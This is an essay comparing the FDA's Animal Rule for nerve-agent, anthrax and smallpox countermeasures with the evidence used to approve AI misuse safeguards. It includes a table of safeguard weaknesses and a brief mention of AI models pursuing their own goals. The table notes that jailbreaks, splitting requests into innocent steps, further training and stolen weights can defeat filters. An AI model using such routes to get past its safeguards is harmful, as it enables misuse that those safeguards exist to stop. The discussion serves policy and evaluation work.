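# Evidence standards for approving AI safeguards against attacks that cannot ethically be staged

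## Why some defenses cannot be tested against the real thing

Surrogate evidence is evidence from a stand-in for the real outcome, subjects or exposure. People use it when they cannot run the real test, and for some defenses it is the only option. To learn in the usual way whether an antidote to a nerve agent works, doctors would have to poison healthy volunteers, give half of them the antidote and count the deaths. To learn whether the safeguards on an artificial intelligence (AI) model stop people from using it to build a weapon, the developer would have to let a real attacker try. Neither test is permissible. For the medical problem, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had regulations called the Animal Rule since 2002, and it has approved treatments for anthrax, radiation sickness and nerve agents under them. AI developers have faced their own version of the problem in earnest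 only since 2025.

### How a medicine normally gets approved

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first give the FDA what the law calls substantial evidence of effectiveness. That means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. The FDA's latest guidance on meeting this standard is *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft released in June. Much of it deals with the problem that patients improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. Diseases run their course, people who expect to feel better often do, and investigators who hope for a result are inclined to see one.

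This is why investigators test drugs in controlled trials. They recruit patients like those who will eventually take the drug and randomly assign them either to the drug or to a comparison group, which gets a placebo, an existing treatment or nothing. Where they can, they keep patients and doctors from knowing who is in which group. Before the trial starts, they fix its endpoint, the main result it will measure, such as survival at 60 days. They then calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the drug did nothing. At the common threshold, a two-sided significance level of 0.05, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work. Even when a result passes that threshold, the FDA has to judge whether the effect is big enough to matter, since a very large trial can detect a benefit too small for any patient to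 notice. The company must also show that the drug is safe.

In February 2026, two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for approval, instead of the customary two trials. They list animal models among the evidence that may count as confirmation. Animal data can therefore support an ordinary approval, but only alongside a human trial, whereas the Animal Rule lets animal data replace that trial.

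The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* explains that the rule exists because exposing people to the threat agent would be unethical and studies after an accident or an attack have not been feasible. Even the least strict of the usual study designs, which compares patients with the records of earlier ones, requires patients. Under the rule, the FDA may instead accept well-controlled animal studies if they meet set criteria and show that the drug is reasonably likely to benefit humans. The company must still test the drug's safety in people, which is possible because volunteers can take an antidote without being exposed to the poison.

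Replacing a human trial with a monkey study loses less evidence than it may seem to. Investigators can assign monkeys at random, keep a comparison group, count deaths and apply the usual significance threshold, and their study may settle its own question as firmly as any human trial would. But the p-value only accounts for chance differences among the monkeys, and adding more of them does not show whether people respond as monkeys do. The study also doesn't establish the human dose. In an ordinary trial, the dose that worked goes on the label, but here someone has to calculate it.

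### Stand-ins for the outcome, the subject and the exposure

Investigators can put a substitute in any of three places, and the substitutes fail in different ways.

A stand-in outcome is a measurement that researchers use in place of the result they care about. In trials of HIV drugs, the amount of virus in the blood can stand in for survival. The FDA calls such a measurement a surrogate endpoint. Its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* grades surrogate endpoints as candidate, reasonably likely or validated. Blood pressure is validated as a stand-in for stroke because many trials, with a range of drugs, showed that lowering blood pressure reduced strokes. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate endpoint.

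It can also go badly. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency judged reasonably likely to predict a benefit. According to IFP, a think tank, several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow patients' cognitive decline, and three members of the FDA's advisory committee resigned after the approval.

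A stand-in subject is an animal, such as a monkey, used in place of a person. In an anthrax study of this kind, the monkeys inhale real spores and the investigators count the survivors. The exposure and the outcome are both real, so the only doubt is whether the results apply to people.

A stand-in exposure replaces a dangerous task with a harmless one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked its Mythos 5 model to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The company took the model's success as a promising sign for medicine but also as a warning, because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Uplift trials, which compare how well people do such tasks with and without an AI model, depend on the same substitution.

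Blood pressure became a validated surrogate for strokes because investigators had measured both. Nobody has measured the real outcome for an anthrax drug or a safeguard against weapon-building, so the evidence can hardly rise above "reasonably likely", the phrase used in the Animal Rule. AI safeguards are harder to test than anthrax drugs in one respect, because a typical test uses substitutes for everything at once: paid testers play the attackers, sample questions replace the weapons work, and a blocked answer counts as an averted attack. Each substitute needs its own justification. However, testers can repeat the exercise thousands of times at little cost, which researchers cannot do with drug trials in monkeys.

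### What AI safeguards do

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, including scientific literature, and what they learn can help a vaccine researcher or someone who intends harm. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, catalogs measures against biological misuse.

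| Safeguard | How it works | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Developers remove hazardous material from the training data | Beneficial biology draws on the same knowledge, and a model may infer what they removed |
| Refusal training | Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests | Adversarial prompts ("jailbreaks") can get around it, and further training can undo it |
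| Classifiers, or filters | Separate AI systems check requests and answers and block dangerous ones | Users can split a request into innocent-looking steps; filters also block legitimate science |
| Abuse monitoring | Staff and software look for suspicious patterns over time, and the developer can ban accounts | Honest research can look suspicious, and users have a claim to privacy |
| Identity checks and staged access | The developer verifies users, or starts with a small vetted group | Credentials are hard to verify, and monitoring gets harder as access widens |

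Most of these defenses work only while the developer controls the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can switch the filters off, so developers count protection against theft as part of the defense.

Recent releases have relied most heavily on classifiers, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how one is built. Staff write rules that separate permitted from restricted content, produce training examples from the rules, and train a smaller AI system on them. When that system flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. The classifier can stop a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative), and the company chooses how to trade these off. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. In August it narrowed the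 filter, which in its own testing cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent.

False positives are easier to notice than false negatives. They turn up every day in ordinary traffic, and the users they annoy complain. The false negative that would matter most is one that a careful attacker has deliberately disguised.

### Why release decisions came to rest on safeguards

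In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) borrowed the idea of a safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why its system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs each step with evidence. They thought that developers of the models of the time could argue inability, meaning that a model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe whatever anybody asked of it. For much more capable models, developers might have to argue that their safeguards were effective.

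The change came within months, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not established that it was, and its policy required the stricter protections in that case. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) traces the same step at the other large developers that summer: OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, then Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI with Grok 4 in August. All four companies now said their best models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. An argument from inability had become hard to make, because models had by then reached or passed human level on most of the biology tests, and on one virology test they beat nearly all the experts in the experts' own specialties.

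Stein-Perlman was not very impressed by what replaced it. He found the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI decent, though short of a full safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and he called xAI's claims dubious. He also considered misuse through a developer's own service a smaller problem than stolen weights or models that pursue their own goals, so a good filter would address only part of AI safety.

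By late 2026, the dependence on safeguards was explicit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everybody, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Since the capabilities are identical, by offering Fable to the public Anthropic in effect decided that the safeguards were good enough.

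### What testers can check and what they cannot

The claim that a safeguard prevents catastrophe combines several claims, some of which anyone with access to the system can check. They can test whether the filter blocks a particular request, and measure how many harmless requests it also blocks and how long a red team (people the developer pays to try to defeat the safeguard) needs to get past it. For example, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, according to Anthropic, one new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases.

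Direct testing has a limit of its own when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at some worrying rate *p* or at an acceptable rate *s*, and the tester sends it *n* independent prompts without getting a single harmful answer. The odds in favor of the worrying rate then shrink by the factor

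[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*)]ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 in 100 and *s* is half that, 458 clean prompts cut the odds of the worrying rate tenfold, which is solid evidence. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *s* is again half that, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds by 0.77, so somebody who began with 50 percent confidence in the worrying rate would end with about 44 percent. If *p* is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and *s* is still half of *p*, 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds.

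Skill helps more than volume here. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe system but only once in ten against a safe one. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts do at the rate of 1 in 1,000. But those success rates are assumptions, and measuring them would presumably require some systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

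All of that concerns whether the safeguard holds. Whether a determined attacker would otherwise have succeeded is another matter, and it depends on things that no test of the model can reach:

- whether anyone with the intent and the means would have turned to this model at all;
- whether they would have given up when blocked, or kept trying for months;
- whether another model, a textbook or a colleague would have given them the same help;
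- whether, with the help in hand, they could have done the physical work.

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards across a whole range of requests. Its aim was to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. This aim is reasonable, but achieving it depends heavily on how long attackers persist and how quickly the company's staff respond, and a count of blocked prompts measures neither. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes. Their sketch of one sets the threshold at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more, and estimating such a probability from a block rate requires many assumptions.

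Experience after release does not easily show whether a safeguard works, either. If a year passes without a catastrophe, the safeguard may have worked, but the year might have gone the same way without it. AI safeguards also differ from medicines because attackers can study a safeguard and change their methods, so a result from March may no longer hold in June. A nerve agent, by contrast, acts on the body in the same way before and after the FDA approves an antidote to it.

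Approval is still possible. The FDA has approved drugs without the decisive human trial for more than two decades, and its reasoning is open to inspection, including for decisions that critics dispute. The remaining question is how much of this practice applies to AI models, and specifically what evidence, short of the test that nobody may run, should be enough to license a model whose safeguards are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse.

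## What the FDA requires before it accepts animal evidence

The FDA proposed the Animal Rule in October 1999 and issued it in May 2002, a few months after letters containing anthrax spores had killed five people. The FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002) contains the final text of the rule, which is binding, and the agency's answers to comments on its draft, which give most of its reasons. The FDA's *Product Development Under the Animal Rule* (2015) gives companies more detailed but nonbinding advice.

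### When a company can use the rule

McDermott (2025), in *U.S. FDA Regulatory Framework*, lists the conditions that must all hold:

- The product treats or prevents a serious or life-threatening condition that results from exposure to a lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substance. The usual name for such a drug, vaccine or antitoxin is a countermeasure.
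- Deliberately exposing healthy volunteers to the substance would be unethical.
- Field trials after an accident or an attack have not been feasible.
- The FDA cannot approve the product for that use under its other regulations.

The substance can be a weapon, but the FDA's guidance also mentions snake venom, industrial chemicals and emerging infections. The agency counts a substance as lethal if it is likely to kill at least some of the people who encounter it.

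Deciding whether a human experiment would be unethical is usually easy, and FDA officials make the final decision themselves instead of leaving it to an ethics board. One difficult case they foresaw was a proposal to give volunteers a supposedly harmless dose of the poison to show at least that the antidote's mechanism works in people. *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule* (Aebersold, 2011) reports that someone wrote to the agency in 1997 to suggest that developers who trusted their antidotes should test them on themselves.

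Feasibility is harder to judge, and it can change. A field trial may be impossible because a disease is rare, breaks out in unpredictable places, or occurs where investigators would be in danger. The FDA cites the international response to the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa as a reminder that trials can become feasible.

The 1999 draft limited the rule to substances without a proven treatment and to products that offered a meaningful benefit over existing ones. The FDA dropped both limits after the anthrax letters, because some patients are allergic to a given drug or cannot tolerate it, and because any one drug can run short. A company can therefore use the rule for a fifth anthrax product without showing that it works better than the other four.

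The requirement that no other route be available mainly separates the Animal Rule from accelerated approval, which the FDA set up in 1992 to speed the development of AIDS drugs. For accelerated approval, investigators give the drug to patients and measure a surrogate endpoint, such as CD4 white blood cell count, whereas under the Animal Rule they measure the real outcome in animals.

The two routes can apply to similar cases. In August 2000 the FDA approved the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax spores. Human studies had shown that the drug reached blood concentrations at least as high as those associated with better survival in infected animals, and doctors knew that it worked against other infections, including pneumonia. The FDA treated the blood concentration as a human surrogate marker and later cited this approval as an example of a case outside the Animal Rule.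 Yet in 2015 it approved the same antibiotic for plague under the rule. Which route applies seems to depend partly on how the agency classifies the link between animals and people. In the 1990s, FDA officials had argued over whether animal data could support accelerated approval for a nerve agent drug.

### The four criteria

A company that passes the scope test must then satisfy four criteria, which concern the mechanism, the species, the endpoint and the dose.

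The applicant must first explain, reasonably well, how the substance harms the body and how the product prevents or reduces that harm. Ordinary applicants don't have to do this, because a human trial shows directly that people benefit. After an animal study, the mechanism is a large part of the case for expecting the same benefit in people. If an antidote works by binding cyanide in a dog's blood, it will probably do the same in a person's. When a commenter asked the FDA to drop the criterion, the agency acknowledged that quinine and Jenner's smallpox vaccine both came into use before scientists accepted that germs cause disease. It kept the criterion but declined to specify how deep the understanding must go, and left this to its reviewers' judgment.

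The company must also show the effect in more than one species expected to respond as people do. Another commenter argued that repeated studies in one species should be enough, as they can be for human trials. The FDA replied that repetition only makes the animal result more credible, whereas a second species makes the result more likely to be relevant to people. It pointed out that many treatments that helped animals have failed in humans. The same distinction applies to AI safeguards. A developer that sends ten times as many test prompts learns more about how the safeguard handles those prompts, but no more about whether they resemble a real attack.

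One species can suffice if it represents "a sufficiently well-characterized animal model". The FDA expected this mostly for infections, which researchers have studied in animals for decades. It accepted dogs alone for the cyanide antidote Cyanokit and African green monkeys alone for levofloxacin, an antibiotic against plague. Both drugs also had supporting evidence from humans. Doctors had given Cyanokit's active ingredient to people with cyanide poisoning, though without a comparison group, and levofloxacin was already approved for pneumonia. Without such evidence, a company may have to repeat its animal study, ideally at another laboratory.

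An animal model, in the FDA's sense, is a combination of a species, a harmful substance and a route of exposure. The company has to compare the resulting illness with the human one point by point, including how soon it begins, how it progresses and what damage it does. The guidance has several examples of models that would probably fail:

- Anthrax kills hamsters so quickly that there is no time to test a treatment.
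- Mice can catch anthrax, but the disease develops differently in them than in people.
- If mustard gas does not blister an animal's skin prominently, the animal is unlikely to be a suitable subject for testing a treatment for human skin injuries.
- Plague from a flea bite usually begins in the lymph nodes, so an animal infected that way would be a poor model of plague in the lungs.

The criterion is hardest to meet for smallpox drugs. No known animal is as susceptible as people are to variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and there are no patients because the disease no longer occurs naturally. Companies instead test their drugs against related viruses, such as monkeypox in monkeys, rabbitpox in rabbits and ectromelia in mice. These tests replace both the human subject and the virus, yet the FDA has approved two smallpox drugs under the rule. Of all the countermeasures, these are tested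 most like AI safeguards, where testers also use several substitutes at once.

The National Academies' *Animal Models for Assessing Countermeasures to Bioterrorism Agents* (2011) describes the available models as imperfect but most likely the best approach, given that researchers may not expose people to these agents. That seems a sound reason to use animals, but it doesn't help a reviewer judge how far to trust a particular result.

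The endpoint must be clearly related to the benefit people want from the product, generally survival or the avoidance of serious illness. A change in a laboratory measurement, such as a blood test, is not normally enough on its own to show effectiveness. Reviewers therefore don't have to rely on two substitutes at once, an animal for a person and a laboratory measurement for a health outcome.

Because these studies replace human trials, the FDA wants companies to take the same precautions against bias as in those trials. Staff who decide on an animal's care should not know which treatment it received. This matters a great deal when the endpoint is survival, because investigators euthanize dying animals to spare them suffering, and an investigator who knew which monkeys had received the placebo could bias the survival count. The placebo group is also a check on the experiment. If its animals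 survive more often than untreated animals did in earlier studies, the batch of spores or virus may have been too weak for a fair test.

The company must also define beforehand what will trigger treatment, because a monkey can't go to a doctor when it feels ill. The trigger may be a symptom that closely resembles the human one or a measurement that tracks the onset of disease. If treatment starts too early, the study could show that a drug prevents an illness without showing that it cures one.

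The last criterion is that the data allow the company to choose an effective human dose. In one method, the company first gives groups of animals at least three different doses and records survival at each. Survival rises with the dose until a higher dose saves no more animals, which shows that the dose below it was fully effective. The company measures the drug's concentration in the animals' blood at that fully effective dose. It then tests several doses in healthy volunteers to find one at which even the lowest blood concentrations exceed those in the animals, ideally several times over if the drug is safe enough. If two species need different amounts, the company should usually work from the species that needs more.

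This method assumes that a given concentration has the same effect in a person as in a monkey, and the FDA regards it as a last resort. The agency prefers a measurable link between the two species. For an antibiotic, investigators can find the lowest concentration that stops the bacterium from growing in a laboratory dish. Because the drug acts on the bacterium and not on the patient, that figure should apply fairly well to both species. Species also differ in how fast they clear a drug. If monkeys eliminate it sooner than people do, investigators may give the monkeys smaller, more frequent doses so that their blood levels follow the human pattern.

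For vaccines, the link between animal results and people is an immune response. The company identifies which response correlates with protection in animals, then looks for a human dose and schedule that produce a comparable response.

### Safety in people

The FDA still requires the usual evidence of safety. If a harmful reaction occurred in 1 percent of people, the chance of seeing no cases among 300 volunteers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A safety study of 300 people with no cases can therefore rule out a rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the FDA treats 300 as a rough minimum for a treatment for a life-threatening disease. It may want thousands of volunteers for a product that large numbers of healthy people would take as a precaution, because many of those people would never be exposed to the threat and would bear the side effects without any benefit.

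The volunteers have almost no prospect of benefiting, and the agency does not accept greater risks to them even when the country urgently needs the drug. A drug that is harmless in healthy people may also interact badly with the poison or the disease, and investigators can look for this only in animals until an emergency occurs.

### What "reasonably likely" means

The FDA may approve a product under the rule if the animal studies establish that it is "reasonably likely to produce clinical benefit in humans". The product must still meet the statutory test of substantial evidence, which an agency cannot waive by regulation, but the FDA decided that animal studies can supply that evidence when they satisfy the four criteria.

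In effect, the proof has two parts with different standards. The animal experiment must be adequate and well controlled, as a human trial would have to be. The inference from animals to people need only be reasonably likely to hold, and the FDA has never attached a probability to that phrase. The FDA's descriptions of this second standard vary in strength. In the introduction to the rule, it wrote that when the criteria are met, one can reasonably expect success in animals to be "a reliable indicator" of success in people, which sounds like more than a reasonable likelihood. Reviewers have a list of things to examine but no formula for combining them.

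Some people doubted that the approach was legal. The statutory definition of substantial evidence mentions "clinical investigations", meaning studies in people, and according to Aebersold, the Public Citizen Litigation Group told the FDA in 1997 that it could not lawfully approve an antidote on animal data. The FDA concluded that it could, and Congress has since legislated as though the agency was right. A 2013 law lets companies agree with the FDA in advance on the design of animal studies that will form the primary basis of a claim of effectiveness.

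### Conditions after approval

After approval, the company must study the product's benefit and safety in actual use once such studies become feasible and ethical. The company may wait decades to do this, because the studies are impossible until an attack or an accident happens, but it must still file a plan for them with its application. The FDA did not intend to send investigators into contaminated areas and accepted that a timely study might be impossible even in an emergency. The agency can withdraw the approval after a hearing if a study does not confirm the benefit or if the company does not pursue one with due diligence.

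The FDA also requires the label to explain to patients that, for reasons of ethics or feasibility, the approval rested on effectiveness studies in animals alone. Patients should receive this information before they take the product, if possible. One commenter had objected that "FDA approved" would mislead people who assumed that the drug's effectiveness had been tested in humans. Another worried about soldiers who take such drugs under orders. The FDA agreed that a label without the explanation would be misleading. However, it dropped a plan to require individual packages with the information attached, because the extra bulk would have made the products harder to stockpile and distribute.

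Finally, the FDA can restrict who distributes or uses a product, for instance to clinics with special training, or require medical follow-up and record-keeping. It does so only when the product's particular risks call for it.

### Qualified models and non-animal methods

Developing an animal model takes a lot of work, and several companies may need the same one. In 2011 the FDA set up the Animal Model Qualification Program, through which researchers can submit a model for general use. When the FDA qualifies a model, it accepts that the model reproduces important aspects of the human disease. It also approves a description of how to use the model, including the measurements that show whether a laboratory has replicated it correctly. Other companies can then rely on those conclusions.

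Even after the FDA qualifies an animal model, each company must show that its drug works by a mechanism the animal shares with people, and that the results can be used to determine a human dose. The FDA may also require evidence from another species. This is sensible because a model can reproduce a disease faithfully and still give misleading results for a drug that acts on a part of the body where the animal differs from people.

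Few researchers have used the program. The first model to qualify, in October 2021, was a macaque model of pneumonic tularemia, a bacterial lung infection. It was still the only one in April 2022, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), a report by the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. By then the FDA had approved 16 products under the rule, all before any model had qualified. FDA officials told the auditors that researchers have little incentive to use the process because it is voluntary, rigorous and expensive. Many developers said the shortage of qualified models had not hindered them.

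Non-animal methods, such as experiments on cells, can help explain a mechanism or set a dose, but the rule requires well-controlled animal studies of effectiveness. McDermott invites companies to propose alternatives, which the FDA would consider assessing for equivalence to an animal test. As the rule is now written, however, even a very good laboratory model of human tissue could not replace animal studies entirely.

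### What the FDA has approved

In 2002 the FDA estimated that it might receive one application every three years. The FDA's *CDER and CBER Animal Rule Approvals* lists 18 products through October 2024, or about one every 15 months.

| Threat | Number | Products and year of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Inhalational anthrax | 5 | Raxibacumab (2012), Anthrasil (2015), BioThrax (2015), Anthim (2016), Cyfendus (2023) |
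| Radiation sickness | 4 | Neupogen (2015), Neulasta (2015), Leukine (2018), Nplate (2021) |
| Plague | 3 | Levaquin (2012), Cipro (2015), Avelox (2015) |
| Soman, a nerve agent | 2 | Pyridostigmine tablets (2003), extended-release tablets (2024) |
| Smallpox | 2 | TPOXX (2018), Tembexa (2021) |
| Cyanide | 1 | Cyanokit (2006) |
| Botulism | 1 | BAT (2013) |

The total depends slightly on the counting method, because the two pyridostigmine products contain the same drug, and the total of 18 includes the TPOXX capsules and the later TPOXX injection as one product.

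The FDA granted only two approvals in the rule's first nine years, although Aebersold puts federal spending on civilian biodefense from 2001 to 2010 at about $54 billion. Six of the 18 approvals came in 2015. At least half of the 18 were new uses for products already on the market, including all the plague antibiotics and all the radiation drugs, so the FDA often had years of human experience to consider alongside the animal results. The approvals are therefore weaker evidence of how the rule performs for a wholly new drug. Products could also reach the public without approval, since the government had put several unapproved drugs in its emergency stockpile.

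### The European route

The European Union has no separate rule for animal evidence. Its general medicines law allows authorization "under exceptional circumstances" when a company cannot provide comprehensive data on a product's effectiveness and safety. The reason may be that the disease is too rare, that no scientific method yet exists to obtain the data, or that collecting them would be contrary to medical ethics. Most countermeasures could qualify for the last reason, but companies also use the route for rare inherited diseases.

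European regulators have more room for judgment because the law does not set criteria for species, mechanism or endpoint like those in the Animal Rule. It also allows gaps in the safety data. In return, the authorities reassess the product every year, whereas the American duty to verify a benefit applies only once there is an emergency. The two systems can lead to different approvals for the same drug. The FDA approved TPOXX, whose active ingredient is tecovirimat, only for smallpox. When the European Commission authorized tecovirimat under exceptional circumstances in January 2022, it also included mpox and cowpox, which people still catch and investigators can study in trials.

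## Choosing the right animal: the nerve agent pretreatment

In February 2003, nine months after issuing the Animal Rule, the FDA approved the first drug under it: pyridostigmine bromide, a tablet that soldiers take before a possible attack with the nerve agent soman. The drug had protected monkeys very well and guinea pigs moderately, but had done little for rats, mice or rabbits. The rule requires an effect in species expected to respond as people do, so the FDA had to work out which of these animals respond like people without knowing how the drug performs in a person with a lethal dose of soman.

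### How the pretreatment works

Nerves make muscles contract by releasing a chemical called acetylcholine. The enzyme acetylcholinesterase then breaks it down. The nerve agent soman disables this enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up, the breathing muscles fail from overstimulation, and the victim suffocates. Soldiers carry two antidotes to inject after an attack: atropine, which blocks some effects of the excess acetylcholine, and pralidoxime, which pulls the nerve agent off the enzyme.

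Pralidoxime works only until the bond between a nerve agent and the enzyme becomes permanent, a change chemists call aging. According to *Characteristics of PB*, a chapter of a RAND Corporation review on GulfLINK, the Pentagon's Gulf War website, half of the human enzyme bound to sarin ages in three to five hours. With soman it takes two to six minutes, which leaves a soldier under attack very little time to inject the drug.

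Pyridostigmine attaches to the same enzyme as soman but later detaches. A tablet every eight hours keeps roughly 20 to 40 percent of a soldier's enzyme occupied, and soman cannot attach to that part. When the drug detaches, that part starts working again, which should be enough to keep the soldier alive if the antidotes have dealt with the remaining soman. Because the drug acts like a mild, temporary version of the poison, it has some of the same effects, such as cramps and diarrhea. Doctors have prescribed it since 1955, at much higher doses, for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles.

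### Twenty years without an approval

In July 1983 the US Air Force asked the FDA to review data on pyridostigmine because it wanted to keep tablets at its overseas bases in case of war. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, evaluated the data. That December the FDA (1983) wrote that it would not object if the military stored tablets in the United States as well. The US Army's *FDA Approval Status of Pyridostigmine Bromide and the Diazepam Autoinjector* (1991) records that the Army applied in January 1984 to use it as an investigational drug, and by 1986 the military was stockpiling it. A 1987 monkey study showed the 40-fold effect that the FDA would cite in 2003. But when the Army discussed its animal results with the FDA in 1988, the agency said that no regulation allowed it to approve a drug on such evidence.

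Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Pentagon expected chemical weapons. The law required soldiers' informed consent before they took an investigational drug, unless obtaining consent was "not feasible". GulfLINK's *The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter of another RAND study, describes the Pentagon's case for an exception. The Pentagon argued that a commander could not excuse a soldier from battle for refusing a tablet, could not ethically send him in unprotected, and had to consider the others his collapse would endanger. The FDA accepted this argument in an interim rule in December 1990 and waived consent for pyridostigmine in January 1991, days before the fighting began.

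FDA reviewers wrote at the time that they had "less than full certainty" about the drug's effect in people, but that extrapolating from monkeys was "not unreasonable". They noticed that Army manuals implied human studies had proved the drug effective. The Pentagon then added an information sheet that mentioned only animal studies. An anonymous soldier sued to stop the use of unapproved drugs without consent. A federal judge dismissed the case on the grounds that the purpose was military, not scientific, and in July 1991, after the war ended, an appeals court upheld the FDA's rule.

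More than 250,000 Americans took the drug. Unit commanders decided when their troops should start and stop, and record-keeping was poor. One of the better reports covers 41,650 soldiers, about half of whom had side effects, mostly tolerable. The soldiers made 483 visits to clinics or aid stations. This experience showed that most healthy people could tolerate the tablets for a week but provided no evidence that the tablets worked against soman. In 1998 Congress decided that only the president could waive consent, according to the Department of Defense's *Information Paper*.

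### The dispute between Leber and Temple

Accelerated approval, a route introduced in 1992 that relies on surrogate endpoints, seemed to offer the Army a way to get the tablets approved. The Army applied for it in May 1996, using the blocking of cholinesterase in the blood as the surrogate. Animal studies linked this blocking to protection against nerve agents, and studies in volunteers showed that the tablets caused it in people.

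Paul Leber, who directed the FDA division responsible for the drug, rejected the argument in March 1997. As Aebersold reports from the FDA's files, Leber held that somebody must show a surrogate's predictive power in humans before any reasonable person could use it to predict a human benefit. The Army had measured enzyme blocking in people and survival in animals, but it had never observed the relationship between the two in people. It assumed the relationship it needed to prove. The species results strengthen Leber's position. A company that had tested only rats would have concluded that the drug was nearly useless, while one that had tested only monkeys would have thought it superb, and neither could have learned from its own experiment that the other species responded differently.

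Temple, by then director of the office above Leber's division, replied in August 1998. He read Leber as claiming that animal data could never support accelerated approval, and he disagreed, noting that he had written the relevant part of the regulation's preamble himself. The regulation required that a benefit be reasonably likely. Temple argued that if the FDA accepted only human proof of the link between a surrogate and that benefit, it would have to reject every drug against a lethal poison, however good the animal evidence and however well scientists understood the poison. He thought reviewers should judge each link on its merits. After doing so in this case, he agreed with Leber that the Army had not shown enzyme blocking to be a reasonable surrogate for survival.

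In September Leber answered that he had not written "never" but had meant that it was imprudent to draw a conclusion about people from an effect in an animal. The two men therefore agreed about the application but disagreed about whether a better one could succeed. Leber was right that no animal study can establish its own relevance to people. But his standard, applied strictly, treats a well-understood poison the same as a poorly understood one, which seems to ignore useful information.

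The Animal Rule settled the matter as policy in 2002. It also made survival in animals, rather than enzyme blocking, the main evidence the Army had to show. The Army resubmitted its application on January 3, 2003, and the FDA approved it 33 days later.

### What happened in each species

The FDA's *Pyridostigmine Bromide Package Insert* describes the main study, which used rhesus monkeys. Investigators gave them six doses of pyridostigmine, one every eight hours, and injected soman into a muscle five hours after the last dose. The monkeys then received atropine and pralidoxime. One comparison group received only these two antidotes, and another received no treatment. The endpoint was the LD50, the dose of soman that kills half the animals.

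The antidotes alone raised the LD50 by a factor of 1.6. Together with pyridostigmine, they raised it at least 40-fold, or at least 25 times as much as the antidotes alone. Low and high doses of pyridostigmine worked about equally well. In guinea pigs, the full treatment raised the LD50 by a factor of 4 to 7, or 2 to 4 times as much as the antidotes alone. The FDA called the drug's effects in rats, mice and rabbits small and inconsistent.

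GulfLINK lists the individual studies. The figures below are protective ratios (the LD50 with treatment divided by the LD50 without it) for animals given a single dose of pyridostigmine or, for the monkeys, the repeated doses.

| Species | Studies | Antidotes only | Antidotes and pyridostigmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 1 | 1.6 | more than 40 |
| Guinea pig | 4 | 1.5 to 2.0 | 2.7 to 6.8 |
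| Rabbit | 3 | 1.4 to 2.2 | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| Mouse | 1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Rat | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Military planners wanted a ratio of at least 5, a target they took from computer models of how much nerve agent troops would encounter on a battlefield. The ratio was well above 5 in monkeys, above or below 5 in guinea pigs depending on the study, and below 5 in the other species. The results also fall more along a gradient than into two groups. The drug roughly doubled the ratio in mice, a larger gain than in the least successful guinea pig study.

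### The enzyme that hid the effect

The FDA's explanation concerns a second enzyme, carboxylesterase, which removes soman from the blood before it can reach the nerves and muscles. Rats and mice have a lot of this enzyme, so even without treatment, only a large dose of soman kills them.

A simplified calculation shows why this would hide the drug's benefit. Let *d* be the lethal dose for an animal without the blood enzyme, *s* the amount of soman that the enzyme can remove, and *k* the factor by which treatment increases what the rest of the body can withstand. An untreated animal can take *s* + *d*, and a treated one *s* + *kd*, so the protective ratio is

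(*s* + *kd*) / (*s* + *d*).

If the animal has no such enzyme, *s* is zero and the ratio is *k*. If *k* is 8.5 and the enzyme removes 20 times *d*, the ratio is 28.5 / 21, or about 1.4. The drug works just as well in both animals, but in the one with the enzyme, most of the soman never reaches the place where the drug acts.

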